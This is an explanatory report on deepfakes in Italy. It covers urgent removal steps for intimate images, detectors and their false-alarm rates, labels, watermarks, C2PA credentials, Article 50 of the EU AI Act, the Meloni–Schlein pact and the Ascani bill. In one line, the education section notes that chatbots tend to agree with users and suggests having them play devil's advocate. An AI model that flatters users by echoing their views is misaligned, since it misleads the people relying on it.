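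- **19:00.** A mother posts the picture in the parents' chat to warn the others. Dozens of adults who had never seen it now have a sexual image of a 15-year-old on their phones, and she may have committed an offence herself. A message saying that an image was circulating, and asking parents to check that their children had deleted it, would have warned them just as well.
- **Wednesday, 11:30.** The Garante orders Instagram to block the cropped copy, which the platform had already removed. Nobody can be sure that all 23 members of the class chat have deleted theirs.

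Sara and the teacher took the quickest useful actions in this case, before any authority was involved. If Sara had stayed silent until the evening, the hashes and forms would still have been available, but many more people would have had the picture.

### When the target is a politician

Euronews (2026) reports that politicians and journalists are frequent targets of deepfake pornography meant to silence or discredit them. They can use the same removal tools as Giulia, but StopNCII and the Garante's urgent procedure cover only intimate or sexually explicit material, not fake speeches. Article 612-quater does apply to a cloned voice or a fake speech, though a criminal case will rarely finish before a vote. Prosecutors can act without a complaint if the target is a public authority attacked because of its official functions.

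A well-known politician can reach the public within minutes, as Meloni did in May when she posted a fake image of herself with a warning. But a denial can introduce the fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it. Flora made a similar point in 2020, when he asked the press not to name the Telegram groups that traded intimate images, because naming them helped people join, as AGI reported. He was not advising politicians about deepfakes, but the same reasoning applies.

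If only a few hundred people have seen a fake, the politician is probably better off reporting it to the platform and preparing a reply in case it spreads. Once newspapers are asking about it or large accounts are sharing it, staying silent becomes riskier than replying. The reply should describe the fake without reposting it and offer something that others can check, such as the full recording of the real speech or proof that the politician was elsewhere.

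A local politician is in a harder position because she may attract the same kind of abuse as a prime minister but cannot count on national newspapers to publish the correction. If the fake is sexual, the procedure for Giulia suits her better than a public statement does.

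## Preparing for the next fake: detection, labels and education

Flora has said much more about helping victims than about preparing for the next fake. His recorded views on preparation concern education and personal vigilance. He has addressed detection only indirectly, and he has no documented position on AI labels or the election rules that Italian politicians have proposed.

### Detection software

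Flora's 2023 remark that machines could not yet filter out the noise was about selecting news, not spotting deepfakes.

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of real and fake examples. In a face swap, the middle of the face comes from one person and the hair, ears and jaw from another, so a detector can look for skin texture or lighting that changes along the join. It can also look for blurring around the mouth and eyes, flicker between frames, or lip movements that do not match the sounds. It then gives the clip a score, and the user sets the threshold above which clips are flagged. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips.

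These traces depend on the tool that made the fake. A detector trained to find the join in a face swap may miss a fully generated video, which has no join. Messaging apps also compress clips, which can wipe out faint traces.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate fakes from real material, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older academic collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but every new generation of tools for making fakes can cause the same drop.

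Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real clips | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of clips that are fake, d the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of real clips it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This share depends heavily on p. If a fact-checker tested only suspicious clips, half of which were fake, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

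A detector is therefore more useful for choosing which clips a person should examine than for deciding what to delete. The 495 false alarms also matter politically, because a politician caught on a real recording could cite such an alarm as proof that the recording was fake. A Swiss police leaflet, SKP PSC's *Minaccia dei deepfake* (2026), advises caution with any tool that promises to identify deepfakes with certainty, and says that deepfakes can look very realistic even to specialists.

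### Labels, watermarks and provenance credentials

A visible label tells viewers that AI made or altered something, but they may miss or ignore it. During the 2026 American midterm campaign, the Republicans' national campaign committee published a deepfake of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, speaking words assembled from his old social media posts. According to Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea*, the video did say "AI generated", but in small letters in the bottom corner that nobody reads. The claim that nobody reads them is an impression rather than a measured finding.

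A deepfake may still influence people who have read a label identifying it as fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when judging the person, even after a warning that the video was a deepfake.

Labels can also discredit things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that 4,976 participants in the US and UK rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers partly treat a label about how content was made as a judgment of whether it is true.

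A watermark is a pattern that software hides in the content itself, for example in tiny changes to an image's pixels. It is invisible to people but can be found with a matching detector. Google's SynthID works this way. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or edited the file. A missing watermark proves very little, because the forger may have used a tool that doesn't add one or damaged the pattern by editing the picture.

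Provenance credentials are cryptographically signed data attached to a file that record where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash of the file, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. This hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, unlike the hashes StopNCII uses, which are meant to survive small changes. Editing software can add each later change to the record and sign it again.

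Some Sony, Nikon and Leica cameras already write these credentials, and Photoshop can too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The newspaper also notes that C2PA records a file's origin and does not detect AI. Someone who wants to deceive can create a file without credentials or remove them by taking a screenshot. In Cooper's *Beyond deepfakes*, the Adobe scientist John Collomosse describes a partial remedy that combines the signed data with a watermark and a fingerprint of the image. If someone strips the data, software can use the watermark and fingerprint to find the original record, if someone stored one.

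Credentials cannot prove that a caption is true. A correctly signed photograph of a real explosion can still circulate with the wrong city and year. Renato Brunetta, a former minister who heads the advisory council CNEL, and Rosario Cerra made this point in Il Foglio's *The web’s cards are on the table. Beyond the Meloni–Schlein pact* (2026). They proposed labelling synthetic material and signing authentic material. Signing is more promising for newspapers and parties, because they have a reason to prove that their recordings are genuine, while forgers have no reason to label fakes. But signing would not help with the real footage and false interpretations that Flora described to MOW.

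Brunetta and Cerra also want the most exposed accounts to have the option of a certified identity, with a third party keeping the person's real name. Flora has not addressed that proposal, but he has warned about a related one. In a March 2026 episode on American court rulings against Meta and YouTube, he said that making platforms more responsible could bring mass surveillance disguised as the protection of minors (Flora, 2026).

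### What Article 50 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some labelling compulsory. Article 50 puts different duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on those that use them:

- Suppliers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read, as far as this is technically feasible.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously satirical or artistic works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.
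- Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and Brunetta and Cerra gave the same date a week beforehand. Older tools may have longer to add machine-readable marks, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

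The Act's labelling duty leaves a large gap because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. A political party's communications office must label its deepfakes, but a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate does not have to. The company behind the app must mark the output, though a mark that only machines can read does not help a girl whose classmates are sharing the picture.

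Much depends on whether platforms read the marks and show them to users. Cecilia Pasquini, a researcher at FBK, has worked in two European groups drafting a code of practice for Article 50, which covers signed metadata and watermarks. FBK considers adoption the main challenge.

### Education and vigilance

In March 2026 Flora interviewed Raffaele Gaito, who had just published a practical guide to AI. According to the episode's description, they discussed "cognitive debt", which people build up when they stop thinking once an AI has given them an answer. They asked whether schools should still test memory, and whether students were losing logic and critical thinking. They also suggested telling a chatbot to play devil's advocate, since models tend to agree with the user. This advice fits Flora's belief that people accept whatever matches their prejudices, though the episode was not about deepfakes.

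A week later he took a harder line. Italy's highest court had upheld the dismissal of a long-serving employee who fell for a phishing message and sent scammers €15,800. Flora concluded that it was perhaps time to stop blaming a lack of training, and that people should at least be vigilant and responsible.

That advice is reasonable for a clumsy email but a poor defence against a good deepfake. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were fakes. The employee reportedly suspected a scam at first but was reassured by seeing familiar faces on the call. A rule requiring staff to ring a colleague back on a known number before moving large sums would have protected the firm better than the employee's alertness did. Some families now agree on a secret word for the same reason, as Brunetta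 and Cerra mention.

Training can help people recognise deepfakes, at least in images. *Digital Literacy Interventions Can Boost Humans in Discerning Deepfakes* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared five kinds of lesson: written tips on common flaws, pictures of those flaws, a game, repeated practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images. The lessons improved recognition of deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without making participants more suspicious of real images.

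Broader warnings have had worse side effects. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also made people less likely to believe true ones. This matches the earlier experiment, in which voters warned about deepfakes dismissed real videos. The difference may be that Geissler and colleagues taught people to compare real and fake images, whereas general warnings mainly encourage suspicion.

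Lessons about visual flaws also go out of date. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the tools that make fakes are improving faster than people's ability to spot fakes. A pupil who learned in 2023 to check images by counting fingers would now mistake many fakes for real images.

Checking where something came from is a more durable skill. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues (2022) studied 499 American high-school students. Some had six lessons on leaving an unfamiliar website to look it up in other sources, as professional fact-checkers do. They became better at judging credibility than students who had their usual classes. The lessons were not about deepfakes, but the method works on a video of any quality because it does not depend on how the video looks. An Italian school with only a few hours to spare would probably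 do best to teach this method and tell pupils whom to contact if a classmate's picture appears.

### The Meloni–Schlein agreement

In an interview with Il Foglio on 22 July 2026, Schlein proposed that all parties commit to "not using artificial intelligence to attribute fabricated words or deeds to opponents". Meloni accepted the same day and told the newspaper that she had raised the issue first, according to Il Foglio's *Meloni says yes to the AI pact with Schlein* (2026).

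The agreement is a promise between rivals, and the newspaper's account of it includes no sanctions, no body to judge complaints and no procedure for removing a video. As Brunetta and Cerra put it, people who fabricate information do not sign agreements. The wording covers only opponents, so it might not stop a party from inventing a scene with a neutral figure such as the president, as Vannacci's pardon video did. It also applies only to parties, not to their anonymous supporters. The false photograph of Tajani that Modica reported in November appeared less than four months after the agreement, but it is not evidence that a party broke its promise unless someone identifies who made it.

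The public promise could still be useful, because journalists can hold a party's leader to it if the party publishes a deepfake of an opponent during the 2027 general election campaign. That may deter a mainstream party that cares about its reputation, but it gives little protection against a foreign operator or a fringe party that wants attention.

### The Ascani bill

Anna Ascani, a Democratic Party deputy, wants legal penalties for deceptive AI content aimed at voters. *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212* (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2025) would ban such content once an election or referendum is called. AI content would need a watermark and a visible notice at its beginning and end. AGCOM could fine offenders, order internet providers to block sites and require a public notice that the content was false. Anyone who spread such content to distort a vote would face one to four years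 in prison.

The bill mainly aims to get fakes removed quickly. A victim would ask the platform to remove the content and send AGCOM a copy of the request. If the platform had not acted after 24 hours, AGCOM could issue an order without first hearing the other side, and the platform would have 30 minutes to comply. Ascani told Sesto, in *Ascani (Pd): 'Vote 2027, sanctions are needed'*, that the existing deepfake offence is not enough because a criminal trial takes much longer than a campaign. She is right, but the bill gives the platform 24 hours to act and sets no deadline for AGCOM's decision. If a candidate complained on the Friday evening before a Sunday vote, the fake could stay up until Saturday evening even if AGCOM decided at once.

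Other parts of the bill need more work. It would let AGCOM block internet addresses used only for illegal activity. That suits a website built to spread fakes but not a single Instagram post, whose removal would still depend on the platform. The exception for satire lists broadcasters, streaming services, newspapers and online publications, but not individual comedians with social media accounts. AGCOM would also receive no new resources for the work except a share of the fines.

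The bill also overlaps with EU law. Article 50 already requires labels on deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act sets common rules for how platforms handle illegal content, which leave national parliaments little room to add their own. A platform could argue that Italy has no power to impose a 30-minute deadline. The best reply is that Article 50 provides no quick way to remove an unlabelled fake before a vote, and that the Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline in hours for removing illegal content. This is a good argument for the fast procedure but a weak one for a second set of labelling rules. Ascani's argument about slow trials concerns criminal law and does not settle the question. Some of the bill would only implement EU law, by naming AGCOM and the Garante to supervise the EU's rules on political advertising.

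Ascani and colleagues cite Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. They say the court objected to manipulation on a social media platform and to the opaque use of digital technology and AI. Removing deepfakes would address only a small part of those problems. The bill's ban would also begin only once a vote has been called, so it would not cover the years of preparation that Flora considers decisive.

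In the interview with Sesto, during the referendum campaign of early 2026, Ascani said members of the majority shared her concern but that the government had offered no dialogue. The only response so far had been amendments to delete the bill's provisions. The bill had probably not become law by late July, when Brunetta and Cerra's list of Italy's existing tools included the deepfake offence but not the bill.

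### Meloni's voice as a trade mark

In October 2026 Meloni applied to register her voice as a trade mark, which would protect only her. Musicians including Taylor Swift and Giusy Ferreri had already done the same, according to Zitelli. If the EU's intellectual property office accepts the recording, she could act against companies that use the sound, or something confusingly similar, to sell goods or services. That might help against an advertisement in which a cloned Meloni recommends an investment, although a clone that never says "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" could be different enough from the four-second recording to fall outside the trade mark. Because a trade mark protects against commercial use, it would help little against an anonymous political fake, and it does nothing for people whose voices have no commercial value.
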